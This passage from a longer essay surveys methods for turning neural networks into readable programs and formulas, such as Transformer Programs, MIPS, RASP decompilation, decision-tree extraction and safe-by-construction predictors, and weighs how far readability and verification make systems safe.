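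Ronak Mehta, who works on AI safety, proposes building whole networks from weights confined to bounded shapes, where each corner stands for a discrete choice. An ordinary weight can be any real number, and no value is inherently more meaningful than another. For a choice among three options, the shape contains every list of three non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The corner (0, 1, 0) means "take the second option", while at a point such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) only the third option has been ruled out. For matrices, every row and every column must sum to 1, and the corners are the possible reorderings of the inputs. Two inputs give two corners, and ten inputs give about 3.6 million.

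A ball is also bounded, but its surface is smooth, so no point on it stands out as an interpretation. However, the usual function for keeping numbers inside a shape with corners takes extra computation and tends to make gradients vanish, and Mehta's early experiments suggest that these networks are hard to train.

### What rounding can break

Training need not end at a corner. Suppose p ends at 0.6 and a later layer needs the difference a − b. The relaxed step outputs only (2p − 1)(a − b), or 0.2(a − b), so the later layer learns to multiply by 5, and the network's answer is exactly right. If the designer then rounds p to 1, the step outputs the full difference, but the later layer still multiplies by 5, so the answer is five times too large.

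Retraining the later layer with p fixed at 1 would repair this. But p may have ended at 0.6 because the task needs the original order in 60% of cases and a swap in the other 40%. In that case retraining can't help, because neither p = 0 nor p = 1 is right for every case, and the program needs a condition that the designer didn't include.

Designers usually lower a setting called the temperature during training, which pushes each mixture towards a single option. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proved that this does not guarantee a good rounded network. In the networks Gerlach studied, each neuron learns which of the 16 possible functions of two bits to compute. Training uses a mixture of the 16, and rounding keeps the likeliest. The rounded network can be worse than the best discrete one by a fixed amount, even when the relaxed network,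 which uses the mixtures, is the best possible and every neuron puts almost all its weight on one function.

Small uncertainties can add up, as when a signal of 1 passes through a chain of 1,000 switches that each give "pass" a weight of 0.999 and "block" a weight of 0.001. The relaxed chain outputs 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This output minimizes squared error if the right answer is 1 in 37% of cases and 0 in the rest, and the input can't be used to tell these cases apart. Rounding sets every switch to "pass", so the chain always outputs 1 and is wrong 63% of the time. Blocking a single switch would make it always output 0, which is wrong only 37% of the time.

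Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, added random noise to the choices during training and reduced the difference in performance between relaxed and rounded networks by 98%. The rounded network then behaves like the relaxed one, but Gerlach points out that it isn't necessarily the best discrete network. Gerlach's own method fixes a neuron's choice only when the gradient predicts that doing so will lower the loss, and then lets the remaining neurons adapt. In tests on small photographs, this prediction closely matched the real effect of fixing a choice, while the neuron's certainty predicted it poorly.

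### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) applied relaxation to transformers in *Learning Transformer Programs*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or symbol) in its input. Attention heads move information between positions, and feed-forward layers transform it at each position. All of them normally add their results to the same list, so a reader can't tell which part of the network a number came from.

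In a Transformer Program, each position holds named variables, each of which takes one of a fixed set of values. The first two variables are the token and its position. Every head and layer then writes its result to a new variable.

The main type of attention head here copies one value from one position, whereas an ordinary head blends information from many. It selects one variable to read at the current position, one to compare it with elsewhere, and one to copy. A table maps each value at the current position to the value to look for elsewhere. If several positions match, the head copies from the nearest, and if none match, it copies from the first token. A second type of head counts matches. Feed-forward layers become lookup tables that read two variables and write one.

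Training relaxes all these choices into probabilities, from which the network draws noisy samples as the temperature falls from 3 to 0.01. After training, the method keeps the most likely option for each choice and writes every head as a short Python function made of "if" statements. The program's last step, which adds up scores for the possible answers, still uses real-valued weights.

In a small test, the input alternates letters and numbers, and the program must output the number that followed the current letter earlier. For "a1b2b2a", the answer is 1. The learned program uses two heads. The first copies the previous token to each position, which marks the 1 with an "a". The second finds a number marked with the current letter and copies it. The program made no mistakes on new sequences.

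Friedman and colleagues then tested the method on seven standard exercises, with inputs of up to 8 or 16 tokens. The programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of them, including sorting and reversing a sequence. The worst result was 75.7%, for listing symbols in order of frequency. A program for finding names in news reports scored 76.1 on a standard measure, compared with 70.5 for an unrestricted transformer trained on the same data. On four sentence-classification datasets, the programs scored at most three points below the unrestricted transformer. But a method that ignores word order did almost as well on two of those datasets, so those two barely test what attention adds.

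The programs had much more trouble with longer inputs. When Friedman and colleagues doubled both the maximum length and the number of symbols from 8 to 16, the unrestricted transformers also got worse on most exercises, but the programs fell more than 50 points behind them in the hardest case.

The failures came mainly from the search, because the class often contains a perfect program that training doesn't find. For example, two heads and one lookup table can reverse a sequence of any length, but a network of that size trained from a random start got only about 24% of tokens right. With the heads' choices and the table's inputs set by hand, training filled in the rest and reached 99.9% in two of three runs. When only the second head's choice of variables was left to training, accuracy was 20% or lower.

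### Whole answers

Counting correct tokens makes these programs look better than they are, because a sum with even one wrong digit is wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 models on nine tasks and also counted how often the whole answer was right.

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
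| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.5% | 39.7% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

With more training examples and a different mix of number lengths, whole-answer accuracy rose to 58.5% for addition and 65.2% for addition with hints. Networks with more attention heads and a different training time then reached 76.3% and 84.2%.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much rounding reduced accuracy. Partway through one run, the relaxed network got 90.5% of sums right, while the program extracted from it at that moment got 14.2%. With more training at lower temperatures, the run ended at 56.1%. On another task, all five runs exceeded 99.8% accuracy while relaxed, but only one ended with a perfect program.

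The code did help the researchers find and fix a mistake. One program counted how often each symbol occurred and was right on every test example. A solver then found that it output 6 for a sequence of seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but had no label for 7, because no training example needed one. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. The frequency-ranking program was harder to repair. The researchers could trace individual errors through its code but couldn't work out the whole algorithm.

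### From a recurrent network to a formula

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that trains an unrestricted network and then makes it discrete. The network is recurrent, meaning that it reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. MIPS searches for the smallest such network that does the task perfectly in tests, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour.

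On simple tasks, the hidden states fall into tight clusters, so the network works as a finite-state machine. MIPS labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers. For instance, if a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5. It then makes a table of the next state for each state and input, searches for the shortest formula that reproduces the table, and puts that formula into a Python loop.

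When the network had learned to add two binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters, which stand for two bits. One is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. MIPS found these rules, where c and d are the current digits of the two numbers:

- answer digit = exclusive-or of the carry, c and d
- next carry = 1 if the carry, c and d add up to more than 1, otherwise 0

This is the method taught in schools, and MIPS found it without seeing any human code. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing on the network could do.

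Simplifying the weights makes even a short Python program easier to understand. Without this step, the program for summing the last five numbers starts from constants such as 198 and 483 and includes lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and returns `a+b+c+d+e`.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had three attempts to write a program from example lists, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS didn't. The benchmark favoured MIPS because Michaud and colleagues had removed every task that their recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly. Language models have since become much better at programming. MIPS failed when the clusters were too blurred to label reliably, or when the network stored information in continuous values, as it did when tracking which number was most common.

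Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, combine ideas from MIPS and Transformer Programs. Their Discrete Transformer stores separate numbers at each position. Each attention head learns to fetch one number, and each small feed-forward unit usually combines two. After training, the method tests whether a head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy from one step back", and uses evolutionary symbolic regression to find a formula for each unit. For the exclusive-or of the last two bits, the result simplifies to

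y = x + x′ − 2xx′

where x is the current bit and x′ the previous one. Of the 24 whole-number tasks in the comparison, these programs solved 20 perfectly and MIPS solved 21. The new method also handles continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express.

The restriction also lets a designer influence which algorithm the network learns. The network usually learned to calculate the larger of two numbers when trained on that task. When Zhang and colleagues removed the units that do arithmetic, it instead learned to find the larger number with attention and copy it.

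### Translating ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers that have no special restrictions. RASP is a domain-specific language whose operations match those of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Huang and colleagues prove that their version of RASP can express such a transformer exactly if a fixed linear formula can replace the steps that rescale the transformer's numbers.

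The exact translation is usually useless to a reader, because it follows every path that information can take through the network. Two transformers, one with a single layer and one with four, were trained to find the most common character in a string. The exact translation of the first had 56 lines, and that of the second had 16,201,616. The method then removed whatever had little effect on the output, and both programs shrank to three lines that measure how often each character occurs and pick the most frequent. This supports the earlier objection to Ruthenis that translating a network into code doesn't by itself make it readable.

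That search succeeds only if the network has learned something simple. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They found short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks where some network succeeded on the longer inputs, and for 9 of the 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) where networks did too. They found no adequate program for the three tasks and three languages where the networks failed on longer inputs. They suspect that those networks rely on complicated shortcuts that no short program can reproduce.

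### Programs for attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) applies a similar idea to real language models, one attention head at a time. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw information from. Hayes and colleagues recorded these weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the strongest ones to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function to predict the weights from the text alone, and could revise it once after seeing the function's best and worst predictions.

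A function's score is its overlap with the head's real weights. If the head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the function predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the smaller values for each token add up to 0.8 and the larger ones to 1.2, so the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The researchers produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. They then matched every head with the best program in the collection, which was usually written for a different head.

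The researchers tested the programs in three running models by using them in place of the heads' own weights, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% in the best case. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 10 means that it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Scores on multiple-choice questions hardly fell until the researchers had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

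Some of those heads contribute little, however. Many attend mainly to the first token, regardless of the text. In TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 and the larger Llama-3B, replacing heads raised perplexity less than deleting them, however many were removed, which is better evidence that the code captures something useful. On the multiple-choice questions, though, even GPT-2 did about as well with heads deleted as with heads replaced, until about half the heads had been removed.

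### Curves in place of weights

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network is easier to turn into a formula because it learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It adds up the outputs of these curves and passes the sums to further curves. Such networks can represent functions of several variables, as with multiplication:

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Here the only curves are straight lines and squaring functions. After training, a user can compare each learned curve with familiar functions and replace it with the closest match.

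Two functions can look the same within the range of the data. Between 0 and 1, sin x and x − x³/6 never differ by more than 0.01, but at x = 3 they are about 0.14 and −1.5. A wrong formula can go unnoticed until the inputs fall outside that range. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tries to make formula extraction more robust. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2025) and *Symbolic--KAN* (2026) also work on combining these networks with symbolic functions.

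### Imitation and replacement

Rudin objects to explaining a black box with a simpler imitation. That objection applies to an extracted program only while the network remains in use. If the program replaces the network, its code produces the answers, and what matters is how often they are right.

A program meant to imitate a network should reproduce its mistakes, while one meant to replace it should avoid them. The binary adder from MIPS is a replacement, and a proof about it covers inputs that nobody tested on the network. The program that got 14.2% of sums right is a very bad replacement, but its code accurately shows how it reaches its answers. The distinction also matters when researchers distil a decision tree from a trained policy to verify it, because a proof about the tree doesn't cover the policy.

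Huang and colleagues accept a program as an imitation of the network if it matches the network's complete output on at least 90% of inputs. If the network is right 99% of the time, such a program could be right as little as 89% of the time, so anyone who wants to replace the network with it has to test it on the task itself.

Hayes and colleagues replace only small parts of a network. In GPT-2, their code selects the tokens that a quarter of the heads (36 of 144) draw on, but learned weights still determine what information those heads take from the tokens and what they pass on. The other 108 heads and all the feed-forward layers are unchanged. Reading the code therefore shows which tokens part of the model uses, but not what the model does with the information from them.

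Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to express a whole language model, because the model's training text is too varied. They consider it more plausible that a model contains small programs for particular jobs. Researchers have already found the two-step copying from the letters-and-numbers test in real language models, and weight-sparse transformers make circuits like this easier to isolate. Replacing such a circuit with code would make one part of the model readable and leave the rest as a network.

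## Whether a program stays understandable as it grows

A decision tree with four leaves and one with 4,096 leaves belong to the same class of functions. A person can read the first in a minute. If the second is balanced and is used to screen applicants, a rejected applicant can still follow the twelve questions that led to the rejection. But a regulator who wants to know whether the tree ever rejects people because of where they live may have to check every leaf, which would take more than 11 hours at ten seconds a leaf.

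A short program can be easy to read even when its individual outputs are hard to explain. A chess program that tries every sequence of moves to a fixed depth may fit on a page, and a reader can understand all of it. Yet it may choose a single move by comparing a million positions. Restricting the search to a readable class of functions fixes the form of the result, but whether people understand the result also depends on its size and on what they want to know.

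### Bloat

Evolutionary search tends to produce programs much longer than necessary. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) cites a standard definition of this bloat, "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness", where fitness is the program's score. For example, x × (x + 1) has 5 symbols, while x × (x + 1) + 0 × (x − 7) has 11 and always gives the same answer.

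In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, Langdon (2017) let bloat continue for thousands of generations. Each program had to use two of its six input bits to choose which of the other four to output. New programs combined pieces of two old ones. In one run, all 500 programs were correct by generation 312, but they kept growing. After 5,355 generations, one reached the limit of a million symbols, although the part that affected the output averaged 497 symbols. In other runs, some programs grew to more than 100 million symbols.

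*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) reviews several explanations for why programs grow. One is that any behaviour has many more long programs than short ones, so a search that can no longer improve the score drifts towards long ones. Another is that useless code protects the useful part. If only 497 of a program's 500,000 symbols are useful, a random change hits one of them about once in a thousand times, so the program's offspring usually still work. Langdon's run fits the second explanation. In the 500 generations after the whole population became correct, 99.6% of new programs differed from their parent only inside parts with a constant output.

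Useless code can be removed afterwards. Banzhaf and Bakurov record what each part of a program outputs on the training examples. When a large part and a smaller one give the same outputs, they replace the large part with the small one. On five prediction tasks, this made programs two to three times shorter. Replacing parts whose outputs were only similar as well made programs 10 to 20 times shorter, but the best programs became less accurate. Even the stricter method can change a program's results on new inputs, because two parts that agree on every training example may disagree on other inputs.

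### The limits of a size penalty

The obvious remedy is to penalise size during the search, as the term C does in the general objective. Any penalty favours x × (x + 1) over the longer version, because both fit the data equally well. Limiting size may also reduce overfitting by narrowing the function class, according to *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026).

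But the search may need some of the code that a penalty removes. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* cites evidence that pruning useless code in every generation makes the search significantly worse. *EvoSpeak* (2025) also warns that strict size limits can discard building blocks too early.

A complexity penalty also applies to the program as written, which may be more complicated than it needs to be. According to *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models* (2026), a fitted formula can contain whole branches that contribute almost nothing because of the values of its constants. For example, if a search adds 0.0001 × sin(7x) to a formula and the term happens to fit a little noise, the longer formula fits the data slightly better, so a weak penalty may not remove the term. Simplification can help, but *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*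 (2025) notes that it adds computation and often relies on hand-written algebraic rules.

Even a perfect penalty on size would not guarantee a readable program. This Python expression tests whether a positive whole number is a power of two:

`n & (n - 1) == 0`

The short program `(n & (n - 1)) == 0` checks whether n is a power of two. It works because subtracting 1 from a power of two turns the single 1 in its binary form into a 0 and every 0 after it into a 1. For example, 8 is 1000 and 7 is 0111, so no position has a 1 in both. A longer program that lists the powers of two up to n and looks for n among them is much easier to understand. The short one also wrongly accepts 0, which a reader can easily miss.

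### Putting people into the search

If size is a poor measure of how well people understand a model, a search could measure their understanding directly. Lage and colleagues, who found that different measures of size favour different models, also tried this. They trained 500 decision trees to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous and another 500 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then kept only the trees above a set accuracy.

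In each round of Lage and colleagues' search, a group of machine-learning researchers answered eight questions about what one tree would predict, given the features of a case. The tree's score was the average time they took. Lage and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate times for untested trees from their similarity to tested ones, and next tested a tree that looked quick to use or whose time was very uncertain. After ten rounds, they had found trees that people could use about as quickly as the trees that scored best on measures of size. The search settled on a tree with few nodes and short paths for the mushroom data, and one with few features for the income data.

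The evidence is weak, because only nine people took part in the mushroom test and seven in the income test, and the differences were not statistically significant. Practice probably explains little of the improvement, since one person who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. A pilot with online workers was too noisy to be useful. Thirty-three people averaged 31.6 seconds per question with one tree, and 24 averaged 30.9 seconds with another that had longer paths.

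This method needs a new human study for every model it scores. Lage and colleagues tested ten trees in each search, whereas a single run of Banzhaf and Bakurov's evolutionary search has 100 programs in each of 100 generations. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) instead surveys people once, asking them what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable changed, and learns a measure of interpretability from their answers. A search can then apply this measure automatically, though the measure may be unreliable for formulas unlike those in the survey.

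### Seeing the model and noticing its mistakes

Predicting a model's output is only one use of understanding it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) also tested whether people notice when a model is wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In the first two, the model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. Every group saw the same predictions for almost all the flats, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

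People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. On ordinary flats, the two-feature group followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. It therefore valued a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom, which is far too much. The table shows whether people who could see the formula were worse at correcting this kind of mistake.

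| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Worse with the formula visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange layout. This fits the fourth experiment, where a warning about the layout removed the difference.

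These results weaken Rudin's argument that a judge who could read the COMPAS formula would see what it leaves out and correct for it. But the participants were members of the public with little time. The researchers saw from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms and used this to design flats that would expose the error, which would have been harder with a black box. A readable model may therefore help an auditor looking for faults more than someone using it to decide one case after another.

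Trees have done well in direct comparisons with neural networks. In a study from *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people worked faster with trees and lists of rules than with a network, and rated them more interpretable. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) asked people to predict how a driving policy would accelerate and change lanes. They were faster and more accurate when they saw the policy as a tree, or as a paragraph describing the tree, than as a network.

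These two studies compare trees with networks, so they don't show how quickly understanding declines as a tree grows. *ReShap* (2026) more recently asked 50 people to work out what a tree would do in the game Ms. Pac-Man, but it used only one tree.

### Building a library of functions

Library learning tries to automate what Flint calls factorisation, by dividing long programs into named functions that suit the way people think in chunks.

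*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that repeats three steps. It first searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using a neural network to guide the search. It then looks for fragments that several programs share, and adds a fragment to its library as a new function if this reduces the total length of the library and the programs. Finally, it trains the network on the solutions it has found and on random programs written with the new library.

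Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number:

- `double(L) = if empty(L) then [] else join(2 * first(L), double(rest(L)))`
- `lower(L) = if empty(L) then [] else join(first(L) - 1, lower(rest(L)))`

Each has 17 symbols, not counting brackets and commas. They differ only in their names and in what they do to each number, so the rest can become a function called `map`, which applies any operation f to every item in a list:

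- `map(f, L) = if empty(L) then [] else join(f(first(L)), map(f, rest(L)))`
- `double(L) = map(x -> 2 * x, L)`
- `lower(L) = map(x -> x - 1, L)`

The new function has 18 symbols and each program now has 10.

| Programs that use `map` | Symbols before | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| 3 | 51 | 18 + 30 = 48 |
| 10 | 170 | 18 + 100 = 118 |

By this count, `map` saves symbols only when at least three programs use it. If only two programs use it, a search for the shortest code would reject it, although many programmers would find the version with `map` clearer.

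Shared fragments are often hard to spot because the same idea is written differently in each program. DreamCoder therefore considers equivalent ways of writing each program. When it discovered `map` from two such programs, there were about 10¹⁴ rewritings to consider, so it represented them all in a compact data structure instead of listing each one.

DreamCoder's library can make programs much shorter. After working on 109 list-processing tasks, DreamCoder wrote a program that sorts a list with five function calls. The program takes the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The library function that finds the nth largest number uses one that finds the maximum, which uses one that filters a list. The same program written without the library has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues describe it as "long and cryptic".

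This is good evidence that a search can find useful layers of functions by itself. But the search looks for repeated code, and repetition doesn't always reflect a shared idea. For example, one part of a shop's program might multiply prices by 1.2 to add tax, while another multiplies orders by 1.2 to keep spare stock. Merging the two into one function makes the program shorter, but if someone later changes that function because the tax has risen, the shop will also order too much stock.

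Formulas can also have libraries. In *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA*, Harrison, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025) evolve formulas together with smaller ones that they can call repeatedly. On five real datasets, the best formulas reused between one and three of these parts on average. One formula for daily bicycle hire uses the same part twice. That part combines the season, temperature, humidity, wind, year, holidays and weather, and includes terms such as the cosine of the temperature divided by −0.19. The main formula also contains sin(2.62), which could be written more simply as about 0.5.

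Harrison and colleagues plotted how the shared part varied with the weather and could partly interpret it, but they found its role in the whole formula harder to explain. They also point out that no user study in symbolic regression has yet shown that reusing parts makes formulas easier to understand.

### Names chosen by a machine

A function needs a good name as well as a sensible boundary. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamCoder's libraries can be hard to decipher even for people who know the notation. In the paper's own system, also called LILO, a language model writes programs, a compression program called Stitch finds fragments they share, and a language model then names and describes each new function.

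In one set of text-editing tasks, Stitch found that many programs contained the pattern "a or e or i or o or u" and labelled it `fn_42`. The language model renamed it `vowel_regex`. Later functions used it under that name, including `replace_consonant_with_substring`, which treats a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel.

On text-editing tasks, the language model used the library better when its functions had names and descriptions. It solved 76.1% of the tasks on average without a library, 53.2% with a library of numbered functions, and 62.9% when those functions also had names and descriptions. The full system, which also tried programs systematically, reached 77.1%. On drawing tasks, naming and describing the functions made no difference on average, which Grand and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the names and descriptions.

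Some of those names were vague. Two functions that draw polygons got names that describe their loops of moves and turns without mentioning polygons. Other descriptions were wrong, including one that describes a constant length as doubling. The language model names functions one after another, with its earlier descriptions as input, so it sometimes repeated a statement that was true of one function but false of the next.

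A name can also be right for every example the system has seen and wrong elsewhere. Read literally, "anything that isn't a vowel" includes digits, hyphens and the capital letter A. `replace_consonant_with_substring` works on ordinary lower-case words, but could change the first character of "3rd", and a reader who trusts the name would miss this. Wentworth's objection to labels applies here too, but the reader can check the definition, which is one short line. In a large program, people rely on names to avoid reading every definition, so wrong names do the most damage there.

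### Evidence at the scale of a codebase

The models in these experiments fit on a screen, so they are weak evidence about Byrnes's 5 million lines. Existing software with millions of lines is also weak evidence, because people wrote most of it. *Progressing on Open-Ended Interpretability through Programming Language and User Interface Design*, by a programmer who used to test and repair old military code, points out that human-written code is readable largely because its authors had to understand it themselves, while a search has no such constraint. The author blames programming languages and tools for the unreadable programs that searches produce, and hopes that better languages and tools would help.

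A more direct test would use programs written by a search, from a few hundred lines long to a million. Reviewers who had never seen the code would predict its output on new inputs, find faults planted by the researchers, and change one behaviour without breaking others. For comparison, other reviewers would do the same with human-written programs of similar size and with neural networks trained for the same tasks. RHO's robot programs would be a good start, because the search that produced them did not reward clarity.

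The important thing to measure would be how much harder the work becomes as programs grow. In Flint's ideal design, a program with a million elementary parts has only twice as many levels as one with 1,000, so tracing a fault should take about twice as long. If instead any part can affect any other, the larger program has about a million times as many pairs of parts that might interact. A result close to Flint's prediction would support people who want to write AI as readable code. If reviewers of the largest programs did no better than those who studied the networks, Byrnes would be right that the form of the model matters little.

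Researchers could test how much reviewers rely on names by giving some of them a copy of the program with numbers in place of names, and others a copy with a few false names. If reviewers did much worse without names, their understanding would depend on names that someone has to check. If the reviewers given false names also missed the faults those names hid, they would be trusting the names instead of reading the code.

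## Whether restricting the class can make a system safe

People can read some programs without being able to prove much about them, and the reverse is also true. Neither readability nor a proof is enough to make a program safe.

The Collatz rule takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Starting from 6, it gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. A program that repeats the rule until it reaches 1 is only a few lines long and easy to follow. But as of 2025, after decades of work, mathematicians still hadn't proved that it stops for every starting number.

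The short re-arrest list is readable and easy to prove things about. For example, anyone can check that it never predicts re-arrest for a person over 22 with three or fewer prior offences. But its predictions are wrong about a third of the time, so a court that relied on them could do serious harm.

### A limit that holds for any network

An unreadable system can meet a specification because of the way its designer put it together. Suppose a neural network g chooses the speed of a delivery robot, and a short formula, limit(x), gives the highest speed allowed in situation x. The designer makes the robot drive at

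min(g(x), limit(x))

If g outputs 12 km/h and the limit is 5, the robot drives at 5. It can't exceed the limit whatever weights g has, even during training, so every function in this class meets the specification. The design is safe by construction as far as speed is concerned, and nobody has to understand g to verify this.

With this simple cap, small changes to g don't change the output where g exceeds the limit, so gradient descent has no slope to follow there. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (Mell, Brown and colleagues, 2020) gives a smoother and more general method.

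Their specifications are lists of rules. Each rule requires the output to lie in a certain set whenever the input lies in a certain region. For example, the robot's speed must be between 0 and 5 whenever a person is within 3 metres. With this one rule, the system needs two networks. G₁ ends in a step that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 5, while G₀ has no restriction. The output is a weighted average:

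F(x) = s(x) · G₀(x) + (1 − s(x)) · G₁(x)

The weight s(x) is 0 whenever a person is within 3 metres, so only G₁ sets the speed there, and it rises towards 1 as the distance grows. When s is 0.5, if G₀ outputs 12 and G₁ outputs 4, the robot drives at 8. Gradient descent can train all the parts together, and the rule holds for every setting of their parameters.

If several rules can apply at once, each combination of rules needs its own network, and any network that could break a rule in force gets a weight of zero. Ten rules have 1,024 combinations, though many may never occur. The method also works only if the average of two allowed outputs is also allowed. If a robot must steer at least 10 degrees left or right to avoid a post, averaging 15 degrees left with 15 degrees right sends it straight into the post. The designer could make the robot always pass on the left, but that excludes safe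 turns to the right.

Mell and colleagues tested the method on a simplified system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. A network scores nine possible instructions, such as "do not climb", and the system issues the one with the highest score. The system must never issue an instruction that could leave the aircraft with no safe instruction later. Earlier researchers had found thousands of cases in which ordinary networks broke this rule.

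| Previous instruction | Network | Accuracy | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | Ordinary | 96.87% | 0.22% |
| Clear of conflict | Safe predictor | 96.69% | 0.00% |
| Climb at 1,500 feet a minute | Ordinary | 93.89% | 0.20% |
| Climb at 1,500 feet a minute | Safe predictor | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The guarantee cost almost no accuracy here, but like the proof about the car that stops for pedestrians, it depends on correct inputs.

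### Trees that a solver can check

Some specifications concern what happens over many steps, so limiting each output isn't enough. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained network into a decision tree so that a solver can check how the tree behaves over time.

Like the search for racing programs by Verma and colleagues, VIPER learns from the network's actions in the situations that the tree reaches. It also gives more weight to situations where a mistake could lose more reward, using an estimate of the total future reward for each action. If the best action is worth 10 points and the worst 9.9, a mistake loses at most 0.1 points. If the worst is worth 0, as when the ball in a game of Pong is about to pass the paddle, a mistake can lose 10 points, so VIPER uses that situation a hundred times as often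 to train the tree. On the Atari version of Pong, VIPER got a perfect score with 769 nodes, while a similar method without these weights needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of the Atari game, so they proved correctness for a simpler game, in which a single player keeps a ball bouncing off three walls. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. To prove that the tree never loses, they had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same claim then applies from the new position, so the game never ends. The motion of the ball and paddle falls into a limited number of cases, each described by a linear formula, so a solver can check whether the claim fails from any starting position.

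The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The researchers examined the failure and found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, so they added a question at the top of the tree to choose a safer one. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. After either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

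The solver didn't need a tree that people could read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's deep trees are not interpretable in the sense that a person could work through them by hand. Readability helped with the repair, because someone had to find the bad decision and change it. The original network didn't make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues couldn't tell whether it made others.

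They also timed a check of how far the inputs can change before the policy picks another action. For the 769-node tree, this took under three seconds in each of five situations. For a network that played from the same kind of inputs, a leading solver of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of the situations and timed out after an hour in the fifth.

VIPER can produce a tree that fails its check, so the method is safe by construction only if the developer repairs or discards every such tree. Each proof also covers only one tree, so a retrained tree needs a new proof, while the cap on the robot's speed doesn't need one when g changes.

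### How far a model can stray from a trusted one

A solver needs an exact specification, and for a decision such as whether to grant a mortgage, nobody has one. There may still be an older model that people trust after years of use. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose measuring how far a new model f can depart from a trusted model f₀:

maximum deviation = the largest value of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

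Here D measures the difference between two outputs, and C contains every input the model could receive, including unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C.

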